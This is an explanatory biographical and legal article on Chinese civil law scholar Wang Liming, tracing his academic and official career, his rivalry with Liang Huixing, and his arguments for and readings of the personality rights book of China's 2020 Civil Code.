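# Wang Liming: Civil Law Scholar and Drafter of China's Civil Code

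## Who is Wang Liming, and what offices has Wang held?

Wang Liming (王利明, born in 1960) is a professor of civil law at Renmin University of China in Beijing. Wang led the academic campaign that gave personality rights their own book in China's 2020 Civil Code. That book's rules on faked likenesses, copied voices and personal data now bear on disputes over artificial intelligence, a subject Wang also writes about.

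### Civil law and the Chinese code

Civil law settles questions between private parties, such as who owns what, which promises bind, who inherits, and who pays for an injury. A civil code gathers those rules into one statute. China's has 1,260 articles in seven books, on general rules, property, contracts, personality rights, marriage and family, succession, and tort liability. In *民法典的中国特色、实践特色和时代特色*, an essay on the Code's distinctive features, Wang (2020) gave three practical reasons for having a code: judges know where to look for the law, every amendment appears in a single text, and the rules are consistent. Wang argued that before the Code, courts often decided similar cases differently because they relied on statutes written years apart and with different aims.

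Personality rights are a person's private-law rights over life, body, health, name, likeness, reputation, privacy and similar interests. Tort liability is the duty to answer for harm wrongly done to another. Under fault liability, the default in Article 1165 of the Code, a defendant pays only for acting intentionally or carelessly. Under no-fault liability, a defendant pays even if it took every care, but only where a statute provides for it. For example, a shopper who trips over a box in the aisle can win in court only if the shopkeeper was careless, while a villager whose well was polluted by a factory can win even if the factory was careful.

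Chinese drafters had tried three times by 1984 to write a civil code. Liu (2002) recounts in *中国民法典の制定について* that political campaigns and economic reform stopped each attempt. The legislature instead passed separate statutes: the General Principles of Civil Law in 1986, and others on succession, contracts, patents, trademarks and copyright. Chang (2008), in *《法学研究》三十年*, a history of Chinese civil law scholarship, treats 1986 and 1999 as the two turning points. In 1999 the legislature passed a unified Contract Law, which some observers saw as the first step towards a code. A Property Law followed in 2007 and a Tort Liability Law in 2009. The legislature passed the complete Code in 2020, and it took effect on 1 January 2021.

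### Education and university career

Wang comes from Xiantao in Hubei province and earned his first law degree at the Hubei Institute of Finance and Economics in July 1981. He received a master's degree from Renmin University in December 1984 and began teaching there the same year. He became an associate professor in 1988, finished his doctorate in July 1990, and became a full professor in June 1992. These dates come from a short Southeast University profile, *Liming Wang(王利明)* (2026).

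Renmin University began admitting master's students in civil law only in 1980. *21世纪民法学课程建设*, the university's 2004 application for a state teaching award, states that in 1990 Renmin produced the first doctor of civil law in the People's Republic. It doesn't name the graduate, but the year and the place fit Wang.

Wang is usually counted among the students of Tong Rou, a Renmin professor, but the claim that Tong supervised the doctorate rests more on reputation than on records. In 1996 Wang published a tribute, Wang (1996), in *新中国民法学的奠基人*, whose title honours Tong as the founder of civil law scholarship in the new China. The tribute shows esteem but does not prove that Tong was the supervisor. The subject of the thesis is also uncertain, though Wang's publications of the 1980s clearly focus on what the state owns and what its enterprises may do with it.

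Chang counts the property rights of state enterprises among the most debated questions of the years up to 1986. Reformers wanted factories to be more active, but a factory had little room to act if it could not decide what to do with its own machines and products. In *论商品所有权*, an article on the ownership of commodities, Wang (1986) approached the problem through Roman law, under which an owner may possess, use and dispose of a thing. Wang linked use to a commodity's use value, disposal to its exchange value, and possession to legal control over both. Wang then discussed the powers that a state enterprise should have in a planned economy that was allowing more trade.

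By December 2004 Wang was vice dean of Renmin's law school, and he served as dean from 2005 to 2009. After his deanship he became vice president of the university and then executive vice president, the senior deputy to the president. He has also been a visiting scholar at Harvard and Yale.

The vice presidency is harder to date. Wang was executive vice president by July 2015, when Renmin University (2015) reported his speech in Vienna to the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, on how the UN sales convention had influenced Chinese contract law. He still signed the 2020 essay, published in the journal's ninth issue that year, as executive vice president. Wuhan University later announced a lecture by Wang, giving his title only as "distinguished professor". The lecture probably dates from 2024 or later, because its subject was breach of contract under the Civil Code and a court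 interpretation of the contract rules.

However, a Southeast University profile dated 24 February 2026 still lists Wang as "Vice President", though this is weak evidence that Wang held the office then. The profile's last dated event is the 1992 professorship, and it omits the word "executive", so it looks like an old biography under a new date. Wang most likely left the post after the 2020 essay. Only a notice of appointment or removal would establish the exact dates.

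### The legislature and the Property Law

Wang also sat in the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In 2004, Renmin University listed him as a deputy to the ninth and tenth congresses, which ran from 1998 to 2008. *物権法制定をめぐる論争* (Tanaka 2007), a Japanese account of how the Property Law came about, describes him as a member of the legislature's Law Committee, the group of deputies that examines bills. The committee is separate from the Legislative Affairs Commission, the permanent staff body that prepares drafts.

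Tanaka, drawing on reporting in the Chinese newspaper *Southern Weekend*, gives the best account of how Wang worked on a statute before the Code. The legislature had asked Liang Huixing, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, to draft a property law, and Liang's group finished its draft in October 1999. Wang disagreed with it, formed a second group and submitted a rival draft at the end of 2000.

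Liang thought the two drafts were largely alike except on ownership. His draft distinguished ownership of land and buildings from ownership of movable things, and gave every owner the same protection. Wang's draft classified ownership by whether the owner was the state, a collective or a private person. Liang objected that separating owners this way treats them unequally. Wang replied that a provision for one kind of owner does not reduce the protection of the others.

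Wang's scheme matched existing Chinese law, and the Legislative Affairs Commission backed it. Even within his group, support for it was partly political. Yang Lixin, a Renmin colleague, recalled that he agreed with Liang as a scholar but found Wang's threefold division closer to reality. Jiang Ping, who headed the group drafting a civil code, believed that Liang's version could never have passed. The Commission's consultation draft of late 2001 took most of its arrangement from Liang and its treatment of ownership from Wang, and also promised equal protection.

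The bill then came under attack from the left. In August 2005 Gong Xiantian, a legal theorist at Peking University, wrote to the party leadership that the bill betrayed socialism and partly violated the constitution, and the legislature postponed the vote. It passed the law on 16 March 2007, by 2,799 votes to 52 with 37 abstentions. Later that month Liang and Wang lectured the Politburo, the party's top leadership, on the new statute. Lawmakers had cut many provisions before passing it. Wang said that some disputes had to be postponed to get a law at all, and that nobody could yet predict whether China would meet its target of a full civil code by 2010, which it missed by ten years.

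### The China Law Society and the Supreme People's Court

Wang's other national platform has been the China Law Society, the official organisation of legal scholars and practitioners. In its charter, the China Law Society (2019) describes itself as a people's organisation led by the Communist Party and as a bridge between party, government and the legal profession. It is therefore not an independent learned society like those familiar elsewhere. Its tasks include advising on laws and helping to draft and revise them. A council with a five-year term elects the president and vice presidents. In special circumstances, the leadership can add or remove a vice president between council meetings, but the council must later confirm the change.

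Chongqing University's *WANG Limin* (2020), which misspells his name, lists Wang as a vice president of the Society in February 2020. This was during the term of the eighth national congress, which adopted the charter in March 2019. The previous leadership took office in November 2013, according to the China University of Political Science and Law (2013), and the ninth congress chose new leaders in January 2025, according to Shenzhen University's *Dean Xiong Wei Elected as Council Member* (2025). It is unclear whether Wang also served in the earlier term or continues in the present one.

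Wang's presidency of the China Civil Law Research Society is better documented. Wang already led the China Law Society's civil law section when the section became this separate body in 2012. A conference bulletin from the China Civil Law Research Society (2012) records the founding congress in Nanjing. The China Law Society had approved the list of candidates that January, with Wang as the only candidate for president. The 150 delegates elected a council by secret ballot, with as many candidates as seats, and the council elected its officers in the same way. Everyone on the list won, confirming the choice that the outgoing leadership and the China Law Society had already made, as is normal for such societies.

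The presidency gave Wang regular contact with the people who write and apply the law. In his report to the congress, he said the society had gathered scholars' proposals for the Tort Liability Law, taken part in drafting judicial interpretations, and trained judges, prosecutors and lawyers in new statutes. At the same meeting he gave a keynote on personality rights legislation. The other keynote speaker was Yao Hong, head of the Legislative Affairs Commission's civil law office. Wang still signed the 2020 essay as president, and it is unclear whether or when his presidency ended.

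Wang is certainly still a member of the international commercial expert committee of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court. On 9 September 2026 the court announced that it was keeping 37 members on the committee until March 2031. *最高人民法院续聘37位国际商事专家委员会委员* (Liu, 2026) lists Wang among them, alongside foreign lawyers such as William Blair and George Bermann. The court said the reappointments would make its handling of international commercial cases more professional and support Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme.

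### Textbooks and monographs

Wang's early books cover most of private law. Renmin University's 2004 list of them includes *民法新论*, a two-volume treatise on civil law, and *民法教程*, a textbook that he edited. *侵权行为归责原则研究* is a study of the grounds for tort liability, and so of the choice between fault and no-fault liability. By 1995, Wang had also edited *人格权法新论*, a book on personality rights law, 25 years before the Code included a book on those rights.

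His best-documented teaching text is *民法* (*Civil Law*), which he edited for Renmin's undergraduate course. Wang planned the course with his colleagues Long Yifei and Yao Hui between 2000 and 2002. It combined lectures on general principles with case analysis, mock trials and visits to real hearings, and the university put the teaching materials online for anyone to use.

Wang's main work for readers who don't know Chinese is *Chinese Law of Personality Rights*, written with Shi Jiayou, a fellow Renmin professor. Wang has kept publishing since the Code took effect. In a newspaper survey of the previous year's civil law scholarship, Wang and Zhang (2025) called the Code the foundation of a distinctively Chinese body of civil law knowledge and urged scholars to work on the problems that courts, markets and new technology present.

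## How did personality rights get their own book in the Civil Code?

Both sides in this dispute wanted the law to protect names, reputations and privacy, but they disagreed about where to put the rules. One side wanted a separate book, while the other wanted to divide the rules between the General Part (the code's opening book of common rules) and the book on tort liability.

Earlier Chinese lawmakers had divided the rules on personality rights. In *人格权立法之历史评析*, a history of personality rights legislation, Yi Jiming (2013) traces this to the Qing dynasty's draft code. That draft put a section on personality rights in its general part and other rules under obligations, the branch of law that includes compensation for harm. The General Principles of Civil Law of 1986 gave personal rights their own section, and Wang later presented a separate book as the natural next step.

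### The draft code of 2002

In January 1998 Wang Hanbin, a leader of the legislature, asked five civil law professors, including Wang Liming and Liang Huixing, his rival over the Property Law, whether China was ready to write a code. All five said yes, and both men joined the nine-member drafting group that followed. Liang writes in *中国大陆制定民法典的几个问题*, an article on the problems of making a code, that the group planned to draft a contract law first, then a property law, and the code last. China's entry into the World Trade Organization disrupted this plan. Li Peng, who chaired the legislature's Standing Committee, wanted a draft code before the end of 2002.

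On 11 January 2002 the Legislative Affairs Commission divided the drafting among six experts. It assigned personality rights and tort liability to Wang, and the General Part, contracts and the general rules on obligations to Liang. The other four took intellectual property, civil liability, family and succession, and cases with a foreign element.

The experts met in April to settle the code's structure. They agreed on eight books but not on personality rights or intellectual property. In *關於中國民法典編纂*, Liang (2002) names Wang as the first to propose a separate personality rights book and says that most of the scholars present supported him. Liang's account is good evidence because he was arguing against a separate book.

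The Commission then spent five months cutting and rewriting the experts' texts. To Liang's surprise, it finally replaced the new drafts on contracts, family and succession with the existing statutes, unchanged. But it kept a personality rights book of 29 articles, covering life and health, names, likeness, reputation and honour, credit, and privacy. After the rewriting, it is unclear how much of Wang's wording survived. The Standing Committee read the draft once, on 23 December 2002, and the legislature then went back to passing separate statutes.

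### Wang's argument

In *人格权制度在中国民法典中的地位*, on the place of personality rights in a Chinese code, Wang (2003) responded to three arguments against giving these rights their own book. Opponents argued that China follows the continental European tradition, and the German code has no such book. They also argued that personality rights are inseparable from being a person, so they belong with the rules on persons, and that they matter only when someone violates them, so tort law can handle them. Wang accepted that each point had some merit, but answered that these rights had been a minor subject when the French and German codes were written and had since grown greatly in number and content. He argued that neither the rules on persons nor tort law could now accommodate them.

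Wang (2016) developed the point about tort law in *人格权的积极确权模式探讨*, arguing that modern civil law was moving from protecting personality rights after an injury to stating them positively, and from leaving that job to judges to doing it by statute. A separate book would not weaken tort law, because the two have different functions. For example, the personality rights book can require a shop to get a customer's consent before using her photograph in an advertisement, and tort law can set what the shop owes if it doesn't.

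Ge Hong (2021), in *中国法における人格権の発展*, a Japanese-language history of personality rights in China, describes how judges managed without such rules. The 1986 statute did not mention privacy, so in 1988 the Supreme People's Court told judges to treat the exposure of private matters as an injury to reputation. Later, to help people whose hair had been cut by force but whose health was unharmed, the court read a provision on physical injury broadly enough to include a right over one's body. These results were sensible, but an ordinary reader could not have found them in the statute.

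Wang's third article, *加强人格权立法 保障人民美好生活*, is more political. It starts from the report of the Communist Party's 19th congress in October 2017, which listed personality rights beside personal rights and property rights. Wang (2018) took this to mean that the law should now give dignity the kind of attention it already gave property. He argued that people who have enough to eat go on to want respect and privacy. The constitution declares personal dignity inviolable, but Chinese judges cannot decide a civil case on the constitution alone, so the civil code has to turn that declaration into rules they can apply.

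Ge's history supports this last point. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court relied on the constitutional right to education to help a woman whose classmate had stolen her college place. Critics objected that the court had no power to interpret the constitution, and it withdrew the ruling in 2008.

Wang also blamed many inconsistent judgments on statutes that listed personality rights without saying what they contained. He reported that a search for "reputation" in the national judgments database found 124,400 civil documents. That figure is a rough guide at best, since it includes every judgment that uses the word, and it does not measure inconsistency. The shortage of rules is easier to confirm. By Wang's count, only four articles of the 2017 General Part dealt with protecting personality rights.

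### Liang's objections and Wang's replies

Liang argued that a code should follow a logical order that judges can use, rather than rank subjects by importance, though he did not deny that personality rights are important. In his view, a rule protects people equally well whether it is in a chapter or a separate book, and whether it comes at the front or the back of the code. He worried that a loosely arranged code could lead two courts to find different rules for the same case, because China had a great many judges, unevenly trained and exposed to outside pressure.

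Wang's appeal to dignity does not answer this, since drafters could also honour dignity with a long chapter. His argument about size is stronger. In a 2017 article that Ge summarises, Wang argued that more than 50 articles on personality rights would unbalance either the General Part or the tort book. In the final Code, the General Part has 204 articles, mostly broad principles, and the tort book has only 95. If the test is ease of use for judges, as Liang said, collecting 51 detailed articles in one place is a reasonable way to meet it.

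Liang's deepest objection was that personality rights are part of being a person, like legal capacity, and so belonged in the chapter on natural persons. Unlike ownership of a house, the rights to life and bodily integrity begin at birth, end at death, and cannot be acquired by agreement or sold. He also saw a technical problem, because the General Part should apply to every later book, but its rules on transactions, agency and time limits would rarely apply in a book on rights that nobody can trade.

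Wang never fully answered this objection. According to Ge, he replied that China had placed personality rights beside property rights since 1986 without practical trouble, which shows that the arrangement works but not that it is logical. Consistent with Liang's view, the Code bars people from giving up, transferring or bequeathing these rights, but it lets them license their names and likenesses. A licence is a transaction, so Liang drew the distinction too sharply. Scholars are still working on the theory. In *人格权法自主知识创新的理论基础与制度表达*, Peng Chengxin and Li Dongyu (2025) defend the separate book by distinguishing personality rights from legal personality, the status of being someone who can hold rights.

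Wang was stronger in answering Liang's claim that personality rights concern other people only after a violation. Liang had reasoned that a personality right is a person's right over himself, so a relationship with someone else begins only when that person does harm, and tort law governs that relationship. But many useful rules apply before any harm occurs. The Code sets out how a person may agree to donate an organ, and it requires employers to take steps against sexual harassment before anyone complains. Such rules would fit poorly in a book about compensation for injuries. Wang's reply therefore meets the objection, although tort statutes can do more than he sometimes implied. Ge notes that privacy first became a statutory right in the Tort Liability Law of 2009.

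Opponents also warned of repetition, and the result on this point is mixed. Wang had said that the two books would complement each other if lawmakers designed them well. The Code now has basic provisions on personality rights in the General Part, detailed ones in Book Four and rules on damages in the tort book. Ge cites critics who find it hard to distinguish a demand to stop a violation under Book Four from a similar one under tort law.

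Finally, Liang objected in 2002 that no country had a separate book on personality rights, and that China should not be different for the sake of it. Wang answered that Germany, France and Japan had codes more than a century old, which were hard to rearrange, while China was writing a new one.

By 2016 there was a precedent in Ukraine, whose 2003 civil code has a book on the personal non-property rights of individuals, and Liang used it to make a political objection. According to Ge's summary of Liang's article *中国民法典中不能设置人格权编*, Liang complained that the Ukrainian book includes freedom of movement and of association, which he considered human rights that don't belong in a civil code. He suggested that people had misused the civil remedies for these rights, adding to the turmoil of the Orange Revolution, the mass protests in Ukraine in late 2004.

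The causal claim is weak, because the protests followed a disputed presidential election and Ge's summary gives no evidence that lawsuits under the new code contributed to them. But the worry about political rights had some basis, since Ge also reports that some Chinese civil law scholars hoped the code could take on part of a constitution's role in protecting human rights. Wang replied that the separate book was meant to continue the 1986 section, not to bring in political rights. The legislature later took the same position. Wang Chen (2020), a vice chairman of its Standing Committee, said when he presented the final draft in May 2020 that the book did not deal with citizens' political or social rights.

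### From the 2015 restart to adoption

The party leadership decided in 2014 to have a civil code written, and the Legislative Affairs Commission began work in March 2015. It planned to finish the General Part first and the other books afterwards.

On 15 September 2015 the Commission invited fewer than 30 people to the legislature's offices in Beijing to discuss an internal draft of the General Part. *Xinmin Weekly* (新民周刊, 2020), a Shanghai news magazine, describes the meeting. The chair asked Wang about a separate personality rights book, and he said it would be the ideal solution. Liang immediately objected that personality rights were hard to define precisely or to exercise actively, and that people would have them even if no statute defined the concept.

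The legislature passed the General Part in March 2017. The accompanying explanation listed the remaining books and did not mention personality rights. Liang took this as a rejection. Supporters pointed out that the list ended with "etc." (等), which they thought left room for another book.

Liang's reading was the more natural one. Wang Chen later described codification as revising existing civil laws, not making entirely new ones. China had statutes on property, contracts, marriage, adoption, succession and torts, but none on personality rights.

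The book then gained support from institutions with more influence than a professor. At a 2017 seminar on a proposed text, the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate (the national prosecution office) said they favoured it. The party congress followed in October.

On 27 August 2018 the Commission's director presented the six remaining books to the Standing Committee. In *关于《民法典各分编（草案）》的说明*, Shen Chunyao (2018) said the Commission had prepared them jointly with five other bodies. The draft included a personality rights book, placed between contracts and marriage. In *《民法典人格权编（草案）》的贡献与使命*, Fang Shaokun and Cao Xiangjian (2019) write that this surprised many people, given the two-step plan.

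The argument over whether to have a separate book died down, but opponents of the book had not changed their minds. Meng Qinguo (2019), in *论人格权的伦理价值*, says they criticised the draft almost article by article, and cites a 2018 paper by Liang as an example. He finds some of the criticism prejudiced or emotional, but much of it worth considering. He calls the book the Code's only Chinese invention, but says its drafting is rather rough.

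Discussion then turned to what the book should contain. *Xinmin Weekly* describes a meeting at Renmin's law school where 30 or 40 younger scholars argued about euthanasia, the treatment of dead bodies and how to prevent sexual harassment. The Standing Committee gave the book a second reading in April 2019 and a third that August. That December, the drafters combined all six books with the General Part into a single draft Code, as Shen (2019) reported to the Standing Committee. The National People's Congress adopted the Code on 28 May 2020.

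### Did the party report settle the matter?

The timing suggests that the party report mattered a great deal. In March 2017 the official list of future books left out personality rights, but the official draft 17 months later included them, even though the scholarly arguments had hardly changed since 2002. Wang Chen's explanation of the final draft also quotes the report's phrase on protecting personality rights.

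The report did not call for a separate book, however. The phrase comes at the end of a sentence about public security, after a call to punish crimes such as gambling, drug dealing and fraud. Wang admitted that it appeared in the report's passages on people's livelihood, not those on legislation. He argued that it still meant more than better policing, because fighting crime was only one means of protecting these rights and most of the published court cases involved one private party injuring another. His reading is fair, but it supports only stronger protection in general, which the legislature could have provided by adding articles to the General Part or the tort book.

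The decision also went through the party's top leaders. According to Wang Chen, Xi Jinping chaired three meetings of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the head of the party, that heard reports on the Code and approved them in principle. The reports covered major questions, including the Code's structure. One of the meetings was in August 2018, the month the draft with the separate book appeared.

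No public record explains why the leaders accepted the book. The most likely explanation is that Wang and his allies had kept a detailed proposal available since 2002, the courts' support made it look practical, and the party report made it politically safe to adopt and awkward to oppose. Personality rights might well have remained a chapter without the report, but its phrase about them, in a sentence about crime, would probably not have led to 51 articles without the earlier scholarship.

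### Was Wang a "Civil Code drafter"?

Wang wrote the texts on personality rights and tort liability for the 2002 draft at the Commission's formal request. The word "drafter" therefore describes his role in that draft well, but it fits his role in the 2020 Code only loosely.

According to Wang Chen's explanation, the Commission led the drafting. Five bodies took part: the Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the Ministry of Justice, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Law Society. Together they set up a coordination group and a working team. The Commission sent drafts to local legislatures and government departments, published them for comment and held meetings with experts. A legislative committee then examined the revised text before the Standing Committee read it. The explanation does not name any scholar as a drafter.

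Wang had access to this process through the China Law Society, whose civil law body he led. But Liang's institution, the Academy of Social Sciences, also had access, so that alone cannot explain why Wang's view won.

The firmest evidence of Wang's part after 2015 is his attendance at the September meeting and his published articles. *Xinmin Weekly* presents that meeting as a clash between two professors and gives little attention to the Commission's staff. The magazine calls Wang a long-standing supporter of the personality rights book, but does not credit him with writing it or say who wrote the proposal discussed at the 2017 seminar. Ge credits Wang for his scholarship, saying that his theory became the prevailing one after his 1994 work on personality rights, and that the term itself then took hold in Chinese law.

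The Politburo's study sessions show how the balance between scholars and officials had changed. Liang and Wang had lectured on the Property Law. When the Politburo met to study the Code on 29 May 2020, the day after it passed, the speaker was Huang Wei, head of the Commission's civil law office, according to the party's report of the session, which Fudan University reprinted.

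## What does the personality rights book say, and how does Wang read it?

Book Four of the Code has 51 articles in six chapters. The first chapter sets out general rules, and the others deal with life, body and health; names; likeness; reputation and honour; and privacy and personal information. China Justice Observer's *Civil Code of China* (2020) prints the Chinese text beside the legislature's English translation.

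Wang explained the book to foreign readers in an article with Bingwan Xiong, a Renmin colleague. Wang and Xiong (2020), in *Personality Rights in China's New Civil Code*, argue that the book responds to the growing demand for respect, which Wang had already described in 2018, and to new technology that makes it easier to injure people's dignity.

### The general rules

Article 990 lists nine rights, from life to privacy. Under the same article, natural persons (people, not companies) also have other personality rights and interests arising from personal liberty and human dignity. Wang and Xiong expect this open clause to matter more than the list in the long run, because lawmakers cannot foresee every threat.

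Wang and Xiong give the example of local courts that had posted the details of people who ignored judgments against them on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They think this shaming goes too far and that the open clause might give the debtors a claim. But they admit that it is hard to tell how far the clause applies to public authorities, because the Code governs relations between private parties. Peng and Li give an easier case. Before the Code, judges disagreed about claims such as a right to mourn a dead relative, and the clause now gives such claims a basis in statute. Scholars also disagree about the clause's source. Liu Shuchen (2024), in *對《民法典》第990條第2款“一般人格權”的憲法解讀*, reads it through China's constitution and criticises colleagues who import German doctrine.

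Article 994 protects a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and remains. The spouse, children and parents may sue. Other close relatives may sue only if there is no spouse or child and the parents have died. The article leaves unclear whose interests it protects. In *注重解释更新范式 促民法典全面实施*, a survey of scholarship from the Code's first year, Wang and Gong (2022) report one view that Article 994 protects both the dead person's interests and the relatives' own rights. Peng and Li emphasise the relatives, because under Chinese law the dead can no longer hold rights.

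Article 997 creates the personality rights injunction, a court order to stop a violation before a full trial. The applicant needs evidence that someone is violating their rights or is about to, and that delay would cause irreparable harm. Han Qiang told Xinmin Weekly that applicants would need only prima facie evidence, not the full chain of proof that a tort claim requires. This lower standard would suit cases of online defamation, which can ruin a company within days, but Article 997 does not itself set it.

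Scholars also disagree about the procedure. Wang and Xiong trace the injunction to the interim orders that the Civil Procedure Law has allowed since 2012. In 2013 the scholar Yang Jiang used that law to stop an auction of private letters written by her late husband, Qian Zhongshu. Peng and Li treat the new injunction as a separate procedure that ends in a final order. They argue that if it were only an interim order, the applicant would have to sue to keep it in force and would lose the speed that makes it useful. Wang and Gong list four competing views of its legal nature. Scholars are also divided on whether applicants should put up security and whether they should pay for harm caused by a mistaken application.

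Other general rules deal with remedies. Under Article 995, no time limit applies to a demand that someone stop a violation or apologise for it. If a defendant refuses to apologise, Article 1000 lets the court publish the judgment at the defendant's expense.

### Life, body and health

Article 1004 protects mental as well as physical health. According to Peng and Li, this lets victims recover the cost of psychological treatment, which earlier law did not allow. Article 1010 lets victims of sexual harassment sue, but Wang and Xiong point out that it does not clearly define harassment. Courts had already disagreed about whether sexual innuendo counts.

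Articles 1006 to 1009 cover the use of the human body in medicine and research. People may donate organs but not sell them. A clinical trial needs official approval, an ethics committee's consent and the written consent of participants who know the risks. Article 1009 requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and not endanger health, violate ethics or harm the public interest.

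Fang and Cao note that Article 1009, the rule on genes and embryos, first appeared in the second draft. Lawmakers read that draft in April 2019, a few months after the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited babies. Wang and Xiong think that He Jiankui's work would also fall under the rules on clinical trials, since he presented it as a way to prevent disease. They insist that Article 1009 binds judges and is not just a declaration. But the article doesn't name any forbidden techniques, so its force depends largely on other laws and on how judges understand ethics.

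The book also doesn't say who may control frozen embryos. Wang and Xiong describe a couple in Jiangsu who died in a car accident in 2013, leaving four embryos in a hospital. The trial court held that nobody could inherit them. The appeal court avoided the word "inheritance" and let both sets of the couple's parents decide what to do with the embryos.

### Names, likenesses and voices

In the chapter on names, Article 1017 extends the protection of legal names to well-known pen names, stage names and screen names if someone else's use of them would confuse the public.

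Article 1018 defines a likeness as any external image by which others can identify a particular person, so it need not show a face. Article 1019 forbids anyone to violate a person's right to their likeness by defacing it or by forging it with information technology, as in a deepfake video. It also generally requires consent to make, use or publish someone's likeness. Article 1020 makes exceptions for reasonable uses such as private study, teaching and unavoidable use in news reports.

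Article 1023 applies the likeness rules to a person's voice where they fit. A company that wants to copy an actor's voice for an advertisement should therefore get permission, as it would for a photograph. The article sets no standard for how recognisable a voice must be to be protected, which matters when software produces a close imitation.

Special rules protect people who license their likeness. If a contract is ambiguous about how the other side may use the likeness, Article 1021 requires the court to favour the person portrayed. Under Article 1022, that person can end even a fixed-term licence for good reason, but must give notice and usually compensate the other side. Wang and Xiong explain that licensing a portrait differs from selling a car because the portrait remains part of the person's identity.

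### Reputation

Article 1024 defines reputation as society's assessment of a person's character, standing, talent and credit. Under Article 1025, people who report news or criticise wrongdoing in the public interest are generally not liable for damaging a reputation. They lose this protection if they invent or distort facts, use insulting language, or fail to check material from others that is seriously inaccurate.

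Article 1026 lists what a court must consider when deciding whether someone checked enough, including the reliability of the source, the urgency of the story and the cost of checking. A local paper reporting a chemical leak within the hour therefore need not check as much as a magazine that has spent months on an investigation. The media law scholar Wei Yongzheng (2021) says in *不同权利平衡的总结和创新* that these rules bring together lessons from court cases that began with a defamation dispute of 1985 to 1988. The chapter has no separate rule for public figures, but Wang and Xiong think courts can develop one from Article 1026, which also mentions the likely damage to the victim's reputation.

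### Privacy and personal information

Article 1032 defines privacy as a person's undisturbed private life and the spaces, activities and information they do not want others to know about. Article 1034 defines personal information as any recorded information that can identify someone, alone or combined with other data. This includes phone numbers, health records, movements and biometric data such as fingerprints. A work email address may therefore be personal information without being private.

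Anyone who processes personal information must generally obtain consent, publish their rules for processing it and state their purpose. Article 1036 excuses reasonable processing in the public interest, and Wang and Xiong give the example of tracing Covid-19 patients' travel. Articles 1037 to 1039 let people see, copy and correct their data, require processors to keep it secure, and require government bodies to keep it confidential.

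The book calls privacy a right, but of personal information it says only that the law protects it. Wang and Xiong see this protection as covering several claims, such as access and correction, each of which can become a right once the law recognises it. They say lawmakers deliberately left open whether people have a right to erasure. The enacted text is a little clearer, since Article 1037 lets people demand deletion when a processor has broken the law or an agreement, but not simply because they have changed their minds.

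### Dynamic system theory

In July 2020, less than two months after the Code passed, Wang published *民法典人格权编中动态系统论的采纳与运用*, about how judges should apply Article 998. In an ordinary tort case, the claimant must prove each element of liability, typically a wrongful act, harm, a causal link between them, and fault. The claim fails if one element is missing, however strong the others are. Wang (2020) calls this "all or nothing" and considers it too rigid for most personality rights.

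Under dynamic system theory, a court instead weighs several factors together, and a strong factor can make up for a weak one. Wang argues that Article 998 adopts this method. The article requires courts to consider the occupations of both parties, how far the act's effects spread, the degree of fault, and the act's purpose, method and consequences. Wang would have courts use these factors to decide whether the defendant is liable, what remedy to order and how much to award. He would also use the method to interpret words such as "reasonable" and "necessary" elsewhere in the book.

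Article 998 excludes the rights to life, body and health. Wang explains this partly by saying that these rights rank highest and deserve the strongest protection, and partly by saying that the other personality rights often conflict with competing interests. A newspaper may have a good reason to publish something that hurts a politician's reputation, but a driver has no comparable reason to injure a pedestrian and should not pay less compensation because the pedestrian is famous.

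Wang says the factors in Article 998 are listed in order of weight. This is the weakest part of his reading, because the article does not state a ranking, and his would put the parties' occupations ahead of the degree of fault.

He also expects the method to make judges explain their decisions more fully. A judge must say how each factor applies and how the factors affect one another, rather than simply announce that the elements are present. Over time, published reasons should let lawyers sort cases into types.

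### One photograph, two people

Suppose a news site publishes a photograph, taken through a hotel window, of someone drinking with a property developer. The person could be a senior official who approves land sales or an accountant nobody has heard of.

- **Occupation:** The official's job gives the public a reason to ask who his friends are. The accountant's job does not. The publisher is a news organisation in both cases, which helps it only if there is news to report.
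- **Reach:** A million people see each picture, which favours both claimants. It may be worse for the accountant, who had no public profile before.
- **Fault:** The editor knew that the scene was private and published it deliberately, so this factor also favours both claimants.
- **Purpose:** Exposing a possible conflict of interest favours the publisher in the official's case. Attracting readers with a stranger's evening does not.
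- **Method:** Photographing someone through a hotel window is intrusive whoever is inside.
- **Consequences:** The official may lose his post, but partly because the public has learned something relevant to it. The accountant may suffer gossip and harassment with no public benefit.

The accountant should win. The official would probably lose, or get a smaller remedy, because his occupation and the publisher's purpose outweigh the intrusive method. If the picture showed him asleep and no developer appeared in it, it would no longer serve a public purpose, and he should probably win too.

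### Does weighing make the law unpredictable?

Critics worry because another judge could give more weight to the hotel window in this example. Wang answers that written reasons and a growing number of similar cases will guide later judges. In *个人信息权益侵权法保护的动态体系论*, on personal information claims, Mo Yangshen (2024) calls the theory a third way, more flexible than fixed elements but more certain than a broad general clause. That defence is fair when the alternative is a clause that merely tells judges to be reasonable, but rulings are still easier to predict under fixed elements.

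*論人格權侵權責任認定中的構成要件與利益權衡* (Zhu Xiaofeng, 2024) argues that Article 998 does not abandon the elements as fully as Wang suggests. Zhu thinks judges should rely mainly on the elements where the Code already describes a typical violation, and weigh factors mainly in cases it does not describe. This reading fits the rest of the book better than Wang's, because weighing six factors adds little when someone has plainly forged a likeness.

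Zhu's approach would still leave the hotel case uncertain. Article 1033 specifically forbids photographing people in hotel rooms without consent, so the official would start with a strong claim. But Article 999 lets news organisations make reasonable use of a person's likeness in the public interest, and the court would have to decide whether the use was reasonable.

### Does the book repeat tort law?

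Opponents had warned of repetition, and Han Qiang told Xinmin Weekly that victims must still consult the tort book to learn what a violator owes them.

Fang and Cao, writing about the third draft, share Wang's view that stating a right guides people before anyone is hurt, and add that naming it also helps in court. The 1986 statute did not mention personal liberty, and they say judges mostly failed to protect it until the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation in 2003. Peng and Li point to the injunction, which is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it as damages do. The book does overlap with tort law, but these additions do more than restate it.

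### Are the boundaries between the rights clear?

Fang and Cao supported the separate book but thought it drew the boundaries between some rights poorly, especially between privacy and personal information and between reputation and honour. The enacted Code partly settles the first problem. Article 1034 applies the privacy rules first to private personal information, such as a medical diagnosis, and uses the personal information rules to fill gaps. Reputation and honour are easier to separate because Article 1031 protects formal honours such as titles, but insulting someone's award could still violate both rights.

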